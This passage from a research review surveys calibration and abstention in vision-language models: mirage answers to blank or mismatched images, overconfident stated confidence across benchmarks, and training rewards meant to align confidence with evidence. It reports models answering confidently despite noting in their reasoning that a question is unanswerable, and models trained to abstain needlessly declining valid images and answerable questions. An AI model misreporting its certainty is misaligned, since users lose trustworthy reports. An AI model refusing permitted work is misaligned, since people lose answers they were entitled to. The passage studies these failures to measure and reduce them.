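which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If questions mostly give away their answers, this quantity is small and training puts little pressure on a model to look. Training sets also rarely pair a question with a missing or wrong image, so nothing in the loss determines what a model should do with one.

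### Blank and mismatched images

Ahmed and colleagues tested the same idea with useless images instead of missing ones. They took 1,000 questions from ten domains, including radiology, documents and video frames, and showed each with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images shown. Ten open models produced "mirages", replies that treat a useless image as if it supported the question, in 45% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 88% (Idefics3-8B) of cases. In a check against human labels, only about 60% of the flagged replies were mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

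For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 74% with black images, 38% with wrong images from the same domain and 24% with wrong images from another domain. Larger versions did better, with overall rates of 39% at 32 billion parameters and 28% at 72 billion. The prompt also affected the rate, as in the experiments by Asadi and colleagues. Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90%.

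Training the models to decline such inputs cut the rates to between 3% and 18%, but it also made them decline valid images. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, abstention on valid images rose from 3% to an average of 15%, with individual runs ranging from 4% to 25%. The best model by mirage rate alone, from a training run on InternVL3-8B, abstained on 44% of valid images.

### Descriptions in place of images

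Losing the image can damage calibration even when the model keeps much of the image's information. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, on 4,500 questions about everyday photographs. The model received each question with the original photograph, with a detailed written description instead, and with a new picture that an image generator made from the description.

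| Input given with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, mean confidence was about 97%, 98% and 99% in the three versions. These figures are upper limits, but probably close ones, since the model was overconfident in most bins. Its confidence apparently changed little without the photograph, and calibration recovered with the generated picture because the answers became more accurate.

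The improvement is surprising because the generator had no information about the original photograph except the description. The study concludes that the model needs some visual input to work properly, and that lost information explains only part of the damage. However, some of the recovery may come from the generator filling in typical details that happen to be correct, since many questions about everyday photographs have typical answers.

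Removing the pictures from 2,017 science questions had a smaller effect. Accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and ECE, already poor at 0.31, rose to 0.38. LLaVA was also worse calibrated on purely textual questions than Vicuna, the language model it was built from, with an ECE of 0.42 against 0.20. The gap was much narrower between the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.08) and its text-only relative (0.03). Adding a plain white or black image did not fix LLaVA's calibration.

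### Confidence as photographs get worse

When a photograph is degraded, confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. In Ferdous's tests, compression, motion blur, glare, tilting and loss of resolution barely affected Qwen2-VL-2B. Its accuracy stayed between 87% and 100%, so a steady stated confidence near 0.9 was about right on average.

Darkening the images had a different effect. Accuracy fell from 99% at half brightness to 92% at 30% brightness and 22% at 15% brightness (guessing among the four options would give 25%), but stated confidence fell by only 3 percentage points and token probability by 6. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% on the darkest images, where its token probability hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54).

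Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, fitted on clean images. The model was slightly underconfident on those, so the correction raised its confidence. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on mildly degraded images but increased it from 0.65 to 0.76 on the darkest ones. A correction fitted on clean images can therefore push confidence the wrong way on degraded ones. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before giving an image to the model, which would at least catch extreme darkness.

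An earlier generation of closed models showed a similar pattern. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) added noise, blur and compression to images at five levels of severity and asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence. Shown a photograph of a sheep, GPT-4V correctly reported an ear tag with 95% confidence. After a little noise was added, it reported nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence. On 36 easy questions, accuracy declined slightly as severity increased, while confidence stayed fairly stable. On 29 hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew more clearly with severity.

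Those models could also refuse to answer, and the researchers excluded refusals from both accuracy and ECE. GPT-4V refused far more often than the others under blur and was better calibrated on the questions it did answer. However, a refusal doesn't always reflect doubt about the evidence. In eight cases, Gemini's safety filter blocked a harmless picture, probably because the distortion made it look explicit.

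The models that Ahmed and colleagues trained to decline black and mismatched images also abstained more often when images were blurred, although their training had not included blur. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 75% of valid images when they were heavily blurred, but it also abstained on 22% when they were sharp. It is unclear whether the model abstained on the questions that blur had made unanswerable or on others.

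### Unanswerable questions and needless abstention

A good photograph can still lack the answer, for instance if a sign is too far away to read. A test of abstention must also include answerable questions, or a model that always declines would get full marks. MM-UPD, which *Dr. No* (2026) uses to test abstention, pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable variant and gives credit only if the model answers the first and abstains on the second.

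In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built 2,079 questions from university-level problems and long documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable by masking, blurring, deleting or contradicting the evidence. They then compared three ways of getting a model to abstain. The default prompt allowed the model to abstain. The second prompt asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and any answer rated 3 or lower counted as an abstention. The third prompt included a warning about consequences for wrong answers. The table shows the results for the document questions. The first figure in each cell is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the second is its accuracy on answerable questions, where an abstention counts as a failure.

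| Model | Default | Low stated confidence counts as abstaining | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17%, 67% | 53%, 66% | 71%, 65% |
| GPT-5 | 2%, 63% | 59%, 62% | 54%, 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4%, 58% | 14%, 58% | 38%, 60% |

The results in the middle column are encouraging for anyone who has access only to a model's text. GPT-5 answered 98% of the unanswerable questions by default, but when asked for a rating, it gave a low one to more than half of them. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 on the same questions, which makes the result look a little better than it should. On the university problems, the method caught fewer cases, 39% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude, and reduced accuracy more. Using agreement across ten samples worked even less well on those problems, where abstaining whenever no answer won a majority was slightly worse than abstaining at random.

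Judging by the overall abstention rates, the strong warning raised Claude's abstentions on answerable document questions from about 2% to 9% and GPT-5's from under 1% to 7%. Their accuracy fell by only about 3 and 2 points, respectively, so most of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced answers that would have been wrong. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first lowered accuracy much more. On the university problems, it raised Claude's abstention on unanswerable questions from 1% to 83% but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 61% to 38%.

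How often the model abstained depended heavily on what was wrong with the evidence. With the strong warning and written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86% of document questions whose evidence had been deleted but only 38% of those with a contradictory caption or changed units. The 38% figure comes from only 85 questions, but the difference is far larger than its margin of error. On the university problems, the model abstained on 78% of questions that asked about something nonexistent and 26% of those with part of the image masked or cropped. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when a gap is obvious and otherwise try to work around it. If so, a test that uses missing evidence will overestimate how much doubt a model shows when an image and a text conflict.

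Edited images can also reveal that a question is unanswerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained simple classifiers to spot the unanswerable items in earlier benchmarks from either the question or the image alone. On MM-UPD, a classifier given only the question was right 90% of the time. On one part of TUBench, where the unanswerable items were tables with blanked-out cells, a classifier given only the image was right almost every time. He and Chen therefore built a test from unedited photographs, in which the relevant detail was usually too small or hidden behind something, and filtered out questions whose wording revealed the answer.

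On this test, eight open models abstained on 11% of unanswerable questions and three closed ones on 16%. When the prompt asked only whether the question was answerable, the open models correctly rejected 78% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 95%, but they also rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable ones. Half of the test questions were unanswerable. In most uses the share would be much smaller, so needless rejections would make up more of the total. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the closed models would correctly reject about 47 and needlessly reject about 300. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, did much better and would correctly reject 43 and needlessly reject 64 of the same 1,000 questions.

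*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) found a similar weakness in spatial questions with hidden objects. No model had both precision and recall above 55% for abstention, so either many of its abstentions were unnecessary or it answered many questions when it should have abstained. *VisionTrap* (2025), like the earlier tests of hidden flaws by Yan and colleagues, found that models often recognised in their reasoning that a question was unanswerable but still answered confidently.

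He and Chen looked for the same gap inside the model. While Qwen2.5-VL-3B was answering normally, a single direction in its activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. This direction could provide a good warning if it worked for other kinds of question, but results from a similar method suggest it may not. A linear probe on the model's first output scores had an AUROC of 0.91 on their own test, but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA, another collection of unanswerable questions. The probe had apparently learned mostly features specific to the unanswerable questions in one dataset.

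### When people disagree about the image

People sometimes give different answers to a reasonable question about a clear image. Suppose 60 of 100 people say a face looks surprised and 40 say it looks afraid. The ideal output is then 60% for surprise and 40% for fear, and even a better model would give that split. If all 100 people say "surprised" and the model still splits its probability 60 to 40, the uncertainty comes from the model's limits, and a better model would not have it.

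A common way to compare a model with people is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |h(y) - q(y)|,$$

where $h(y)$ is the share of people who choose answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it. A model that gives "surprised" 100% on the ambiguous face has a distance of 0.4. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) applies this measure to judgements of whether an image supports a statement, and also checks whether models are more uncertain on the items that divide people most.

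Ordinary calibration scores can penalise a model for appropriate doubt about an ambiguous image, because most benchmarks keep only the majority answer. If 60% of people label each face in a set "surprised", the benchmark records "surprised" as the correct answer for every face. A model that gives this answer with the ideal 60% confidence would always be right and have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40, while one with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0. Scoring each answer against a randomly chosen person's label would reverse the two results.

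Most of the evidence on ambiguous images comes from image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may not apply to vision-language models. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight classifiers with human labels for small photographs of objects and for facial expressions. People gave more than one valid label to 50% of the objects and 34% of the faces, but the classifiers converged on one. The correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55.

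In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority vote. Accuracy was as good or better on all three datasets, two of text and one of images, and the models' uncertainty followed human disagreement 61% more closely. They argue that the distribution is the correct target when people legitimately disagree. This does not cover disagreement caused by careless labelling, because a model that reproduces that disagreement has learned noise.

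When the question itself is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more useful than spreading confidence over several answers. For example, if someone asks for the colour of the car in a picture of two cars, the model needs to ask which one they mean. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trained a model called Ask-LLaVA to do this and had volunteers rate a sample of 100 clarifying questions. They found its questions clearer and more reasonable than those of GPT-4V and GPT-4o, though slightly less faithful to the image. The prompts told GPT-4V and GPT-4o that the question was ambiguous, so the ratings measure how well the models ask questions but not how often those two would have noticed the ambiguity without being told.

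## Benchmarks of stated confidence across models and tasks

Most published figures for the confidence that vision-language models state come from ordinary images, with no caption or record to contradict them.

### An early test on 39 photographs

For *Overconfidence is Key* (2024), Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision in December 2023 on 39 private photographs from Japan, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They asked hard questions, such as how many birds were in a flock or where a picture was taken, and requested a confidence between 0 and 100% after each answer.

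ECE does not tell overconfidence from underconfidence, so they added a signed version, the net calibration error:

$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

Without the absolute value, the sum equals accuracy minus mean confidence, however the predictions are binned. A negative value means overconfidence. Large errors in opposite directions can cancel to give zero, so Groot and Valdenegro-Toro report this measure alongside ECE.

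GPT-4V was right 51% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%, and Gemini was right 50% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. Their net errors were −11 and −38 percentage points. With so few photographs, the standard error on accuracy is about 8 points, so GPT-4V's overconfidence is uncertain but Gemini's is clear. Sometimes stating 0% confidence helped GPT-4V's calibration. For example, it did so when it declined to count a flock of over 100 birds, while Gemini answered "100" with 80% confidence. Shown five octopuses, GPT-4V reported one and Gemini two, both with 100% confidence.

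### Models that reason with images

Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025 and sorted the models into three groups. Instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4.1 answer requests but have no special training in reasoning. Text-reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem in words. The visual-reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also use the image in their intermediate steps.

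The tasks covered university-level problems (MMMU-Pro), video, factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA) and visual mathematics (MathVista and MathVision). Every model wrote out its reasoning and then stated its confidence. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74%, 0.05 | 74%, 0.09 | 50%, 0.24 | 56%, 0.11 |
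| o4-mini | 69%, 0.17 | 67%, 0.07 | 49%, 0.39 | 52%, 0.33 |
| o1 | 70%, 0.25 | 71%, 0.15 | 47%, 0.47 | 51%, 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.32 | 67%, 0.28 | 48%, 0.49 | 43%, 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54%, 0.39 | 50%, 0.37 | 50%, 0.47 | 41%, 0.58 |

Accuracy alone can't explain o3's lead in calibration. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was three points more accurate than o1, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was a fifth of o1's. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so o3's was no higher than 78% on MMMU-Pro and 67% on MathVision. If GPT-4.1 was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 97% on both benchmarks, even though its accuracy differed by 22 points between them.

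Xuan and colleagues attribute the group's better calibration to reasoning with images. That is plausible, but the group contains only two models, both closed and from one company, so something else in their training could be responsible. Reasoning in text had a less consistent effect. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL had a lower ECE than the instruction-tuned version on MMMU-Pro (0.43 against 0.49) but a higher one on Visual SimpleQA (0.48 against 0.42).

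The researchers also tested the same kind of task with the whole question printed inside the image. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, even for o3 and o4-mini, and the instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4.

Another test used IsoBench, which presents the same problem as a picture or as text, for instance a function as a graph or as a formula. Across all problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.43 with pictures and 0.20 with text, while GPT-4.1 had 0.22 and 0.13. Only o3 was better calibrated with pictures, with an ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for text. With text, o3 and o4-mini also had lower overall errors than o1, so some of their advantage may be unrelated to vision.

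The mathematics problems gave the most informative results. Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved 60% of them when they were presented as pictures, with an ECE of 0.35, which implies a mean confidence near 96%. When they were presented as text, its ECE was 0.01. The model evidently did not lower its confidence enough to account for the pictures being harder to read. Unlike Pezeshkpour and colleagues, Xuan and colleagues never paired a picture with a contradictory formula.

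### Asking about the image first

Xuan and colleagues split the request into two turns to improve the stated confidence scores, a method they call visual confidence-aware prompting. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in that description. It then solves the task and states a final confidence, taking the first one into account.

They tested this on the picture versions of IsoBench against three alternatives. The first was the ordinary single-turn prompt. The second asked for several candidate answers with a confidence for each and kept the answer with the highest confidence. The third had the model answer first and rate that answer in a second turn.

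| Prompting method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: accuracy, ECE | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 47.7%, 0.467 | 53.7%, 0.431 |
| Several candidates | 49.6%, 0.462 | 51.1%, 0.447 |
| Answer, then rate it | 47.7%, 0.436 | 52.3%, 0.402 |
| Describe the image first | 49.2%, 0.424 | 57.0%, 0.365 |

The gain is modest. Higher accuracy accounts for about a third of the drop in ECE in the smaller model and half in the larger one, assuming both were overconfident throughout. On that assumption, their mean confidence would still be above 90%, with about half the answers wrong. The method helped most in mathematics, but rating the answer afterwards gave a lower ECE on games. A lower ECE also doesn't prove that the final number depended on the first one. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found such a disconnect after training with VL-Calibration.

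### Newer models on things that are hard to name

In *WorldVQA*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models to name what a picture shows, using 3,500 questions on subjects such as birds, landmarks and handbags. The name has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a bichon frise. For the calibration test, they asked for a best guess and a confidence score. The accuracy figures below come from a separate run in which models could decline to answer.

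| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 46% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24% | 0.69 |

Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of its answers. Only GPT-5.1 made substantial use of low confidence values, and its mean confidence was probably near 67%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was still about the same as Gemini's because it got far fewer of the names right.

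These errors are larger than ordinary use would produce. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that five frontier models all answered correctly, removed some of the remaining easy ones, and kept those that none of the five could answer, which make up 28% of the set. This selection lowers accuracy, which makes a model that always states high confidence look worse. Zhou and colleagues also work for Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, which scored best. Still, the direction of the error matches other tests. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that all the open models it tested on medical questions were overconfident, and that larger ones were no less so.

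### Stated numbers against token probabilities

In April 2026, Dang and colleagues collected stated confidence and token probability on the same multiple-choice questions, for seven models on six benchmarks. On the three general benchmarks (MMBench, MMStar and ConBench), token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all 21 comparisons. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all three.

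On MMMU-Pro the order reversed for at least four of the five open models, with stated confidence predicting correctness better (AUROC 0.58 to 0.78) than token probabilities (0.32 to 0.57). GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide on the same questions. About 81% of its most confident answers were wrong, compared with 67% of all its answers, so keeping only the answers above a confidence threshold could have raised its error rate.

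In this comparison, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.55 on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. An error in matching its replies to the answer options seems a more likely cause than the difficulty of the questions, which is Dang and colleagues' explanation. Their precision scores imply that GPT-4o answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, while the small open models answered 76 to 82% correctly.

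Dang and colleagues then combined five signals into one score: the stated confidence, the token probability, the agreement between the two, the top option's lead over the next, and the entropy of the option probabilities. They fitted a weight for each signal using answers already marked right or wrong, and allowed no negative weights, so a stronger signal never lowers the score. Finally, they shifted all the scores so that mean confidence equaled overall accuracy.

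For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, this cut ECE from 0.42, the lower of its two original values, to 0.02, but AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Like the engineer's repair in the worked example, the final step corrects the average without identifying which answers are doubtful.

Token probability also depends on the form of the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a token ECE of only 0.04 on the multiple-choice questions in MMBench. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the same model gave short free-text answers to 2,000 everyday questions with a mean token probability of 0.999, but 44% of the answers were wrong. According to the study, averaging probabilities over very short answers may be partly responsible for the high mean. Whatever the cause, a typical confidence threshold would accept nearly all of these answers, including the wrong ones.

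### Repeated answers as a third signal

Sampling the same question several times can expose errors that token probability misses. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a picture of three baseball players for which LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Repeated sampling exposed the error because the model's answers varied between "Four" and "Three".

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with an internal signal and with agreement between answers on 842 matched questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement, mainly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. Agreement had the best Brier score and about twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is a variance measure of how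 well a signal separates right from wrong answers.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested an alternative to repeated sampling that needs only one answer and one short extra call. On MMMU-Pro, it beat agreement among ten samples for every model tested, with calibration error two to five times lower. Plain stated confidence was competitive only for the strongest model.

The best evidence on sampling in 2026 models that hide their token probabilities comes from *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used questions and photographs from blind people to test whether uncertainty was higher when the image was poor, the question was vague, or the two did not fit together. Its AUROC therefore measures how well a signal separates such inputs from clean ones, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones.

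For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the spread of meanings across ten sampled answers scored 0.81 on poor images, 0.83 on vague questions and 0.75 on mismatches. Mismatches were the hardest kind for eight of the nine models. Of the 122 mismatches, 113 were ambiguous references, such as a question about "this" when the picture shows several things, so the mismatch scores provide little evidence about contradictions.

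The benchmark also includes the kind of paired test that conflict research needs. Wang and colleagues altered the image or question in items from a synthetic set and checked whether uncertainty rose more when a correct answer became wrong. The effect was weak, with a median AUROC of 0.60.

They also found a simple confound. For the open model Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone detected poor images better than the spread of sampled meanings did, at 0.87 against 0.77. The model refused to answer for 71% of the poor images and 3% of the clean ones, and refusals differ in length from answers. A user reading the refusals would already have been warned.

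### Calibration on conflict inputs

None of these benchmarks reports a separate calibration error for conflicts between image and text. The closest figures are the pooled ECEs of 0.16 to 0.30 from Basavaraj and Chandel, which are based on option probabilities rather than stated confidence. Basavaraj and Chandel released the result for every item, so a separate figure for their four open models should require only a recalculation. Measuring stated confidence would require running the models again and asking them for a number.

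The lowest ECE in the table from Xuan and colleagues is o3's 0.047 on MMMU-Pro, but a model can have an ECE this low and still be severely overconfident on conflicts. If 5% of a benchmark's questions contained a conflict, a model with that score could be perfectly calibrated on the rest while its confidence on the conflicts exceeded its accuracy by 94 percentage points.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about whether two people in a dialogue had reached common ground. Adding one speaker's map to the transcript lowered the overall ECE from 0.25 to 0.17 but raised it from 0.24 to 0.48 on items where the right answer was "no".

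Part of this apparent failure, which an average would hide, comes from how the items were sorted. A perfectly calibrated model that said "yes" with 80% confidence every time would be right 80% of the time, but its confidence would be 80 points too high on the items whose correct answer was "no". Splitting the items by conflict is fairer because an experimenter can identify conflict from the input, before knowing whether the model answered correctly.

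The confidence signal that works best on ordinary inputs may not work best in a conflict. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a text-only study, accuracy fell from 59% to 44% after an attempt at persuasion. Before the attempt, answer likelihood separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.85, while stated confidence barely did, at 0.56. Afterwards, the AUROC of answer likelihood fell to 0.63 and its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.41, while the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.73. If a false caption affects a vision-language model in the same way, answer likelihood could lose its advantage when the image and text disagree.

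## Methods for making confidence depend on the image

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring rule therefore affects how readily a model guesses and how sure it claims to be. Some researchers have changed that rule, and others have added damaged images to the training data so that confidence falls when there is less to see. Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a probe to judge its answers.

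### Why models learn to guess

The usual scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should always guess. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't correct overstated confidence.

The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never a model's best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Benchmarks similarly discourage developers who want high scores from training models to abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper also reprints plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

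OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), published with the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without images. The older o4-mini almost never abstained, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but if each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

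The paper proposes using the scoring rule of Whitehead and colleagues and announcing the penalty in advance. The instructions give the confidence $t$ above which answering raises the expected score, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to abstain, but it doesn't teach it to state accurate numbers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and train it with the reward

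$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Stating 0.3 gives 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is the lowest possible average.

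The model can't increase its expected reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence to avoid the penalty. If it honestly reports its chance of being right, $p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is 0.09 for the 30% answer and 0 for the deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward always favours the answer most likely to be right, and show that some other penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for the 30% answer would be 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, which is lower than the 0 for the deliberate error.

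The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model without vision, using questions that require combining two paragraphs. They varied the amount of evidence by removing neither, one or both of those paragraphs. Accuracy was about the same with the usual reward (63%) and the Brier reward (62%), but expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 with the usual reward to 0.03 with the Brier reward. On six other datasets, training with the usual reward raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the Brier reward lowered it to 0.21.

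A model can learn from the reward only those distinctions that affect its reward on the training data. In the earlier worked example, with 100 conflicts among 1,000 inputs, a model that lowers its confidence only on conflicts scores 0.032 points more per answer than one that always states its overall accuracy. With 10 conflicts, the difference is under 0.004. If the training data includes no conflicts, learning to recognise them doesn't increase the reward.

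### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

VL-Calibration, the method of Xiao and colleagues, extends the Brier reward to images. The model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and then scores each part from 0 to 10. The Brier penalty applies to the harmonic mean of the two scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The visual score needs a target of its own, but the training data doesn't record whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate visual certainty from the model's behaviour. They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much this changes the probabilities of the description's tokens:

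$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t}, I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t}, I')\bigr).$$

Here $I$ is the image, $I'$ the masked copy, $z$ the description, $T$ its length and $\pi$ the model's token probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. $D$ is small if the model would write "parrot" whether or not the bird was visible.

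A model can depend on the image and still waver between two readings of it, so the researchers also compute the average entropy $H$ of the description's tokens. Visual certainty is then

$$S = \log D - \log H,$$

with a tiny constant added inside each logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With $D = 0.6$ and $H = 0.2$, $S$ is 1.1. If $D$ is only 0.1, $S$ drops to −0.7.

The method standardises $S$ within each training batch and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The model is penalised by the squared distance between this target and its visual score. Standardising makes the target relative to the other descriptions in the batch, so it averages roughly 0.5 however many of them are correct. The visual score is therefore not a calibrated probability. The target also cannot distinguish a clear reading from a clear misreading. On 1,500 descriptions, $S$ predicted with an AUROC of 0.75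 whether Gemini 3 Pro would judge them correct.

The total reward weights accuracy by 1, the Brier term by 2 and the visual term by 0.4. Doubling the Brier term breaks the guarantee that Damani and colleagues proved. Without the visual term, the 30% answer with honest confidence now earns 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, less than the deliberate error. The models show no sign of exploiting this, since their accuracy rose.

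The last component, token reweighting, adjusts how strongly training penalizes individual tokens in a bad response. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with below-average scores less likely. For tokens in the visual description of such a response, the researchers multiply the update by $1 + 0.1(1 - 2s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the token's visual certainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is up to 10% stronger for tokens with little visual support and up to 10% weaker for well-supported ones.

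Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on thirteen benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The table shows averages for Qwen3-VL-4B as they added the components.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| Brier reward, one score | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| Brier reward, two scores | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.164 |
| Visual certainty added | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.121 |
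| Token reweighting added | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores instead of one changed almost nothing until the visual score had a target. In the 8-billion-parameter version, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.76. Much of the fall in ECE comes from more accurate answers. If the model was overconfident throughout and had kept its original confidence, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered ECE to about 0.21. For their significance tests, the researchers repeated the evaluation but not the training, so small differences between rows of the results table could be due to chance.

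The best evidence that confidence came to depend on the image is a test in which the researchers removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems. Before training, average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. After training with the one-score Brier reward, it fell from 0.94 to 0.53, and with the full method, from 0.83 to 0.22. However, when they examined the trained model's confident errors by hand, most involved a misread or invented visual detail.

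### Training on damaged images

VL-Calibration hides parts of the image only to set a target. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward the model directly for being less confident about a damaged image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with its original image and a copy with noise over the regions that matter most.

Their confidence signal comes from token probabilities. At each step they take the $k$ most likely tokens, average the negative logarithms of their probabilities, and then average over the whole response. The value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the alternatives then have very small ones. With two candidates, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 2.3. If $C$ is the confidence with the original image and $C'$ with the noisy one, the confidence part of the reward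 is

$$\alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta(C - C')\bigr) + (2y - 1)\,C_{\text{norm}},$$

where $C_{\text{norm}}$ is $C$ after normalisation and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The first term grows as confidence drops on the noisy copy. The second adds the confidence if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

The expected value of the second term is $(2p-1)C_{\text{norm}}$, so a model gains by being as confident as possible when $p$ is above 50% and as unconfident as possible when it is below. Under the Brier score, it would gain by reporting $p$ itself. The second term should therefore help separate right answers from wrong ones without making the confidence values accurate. The first term has a related flaw, since it rewards a drop in confidence even if the noise has not made the answer less reliable.

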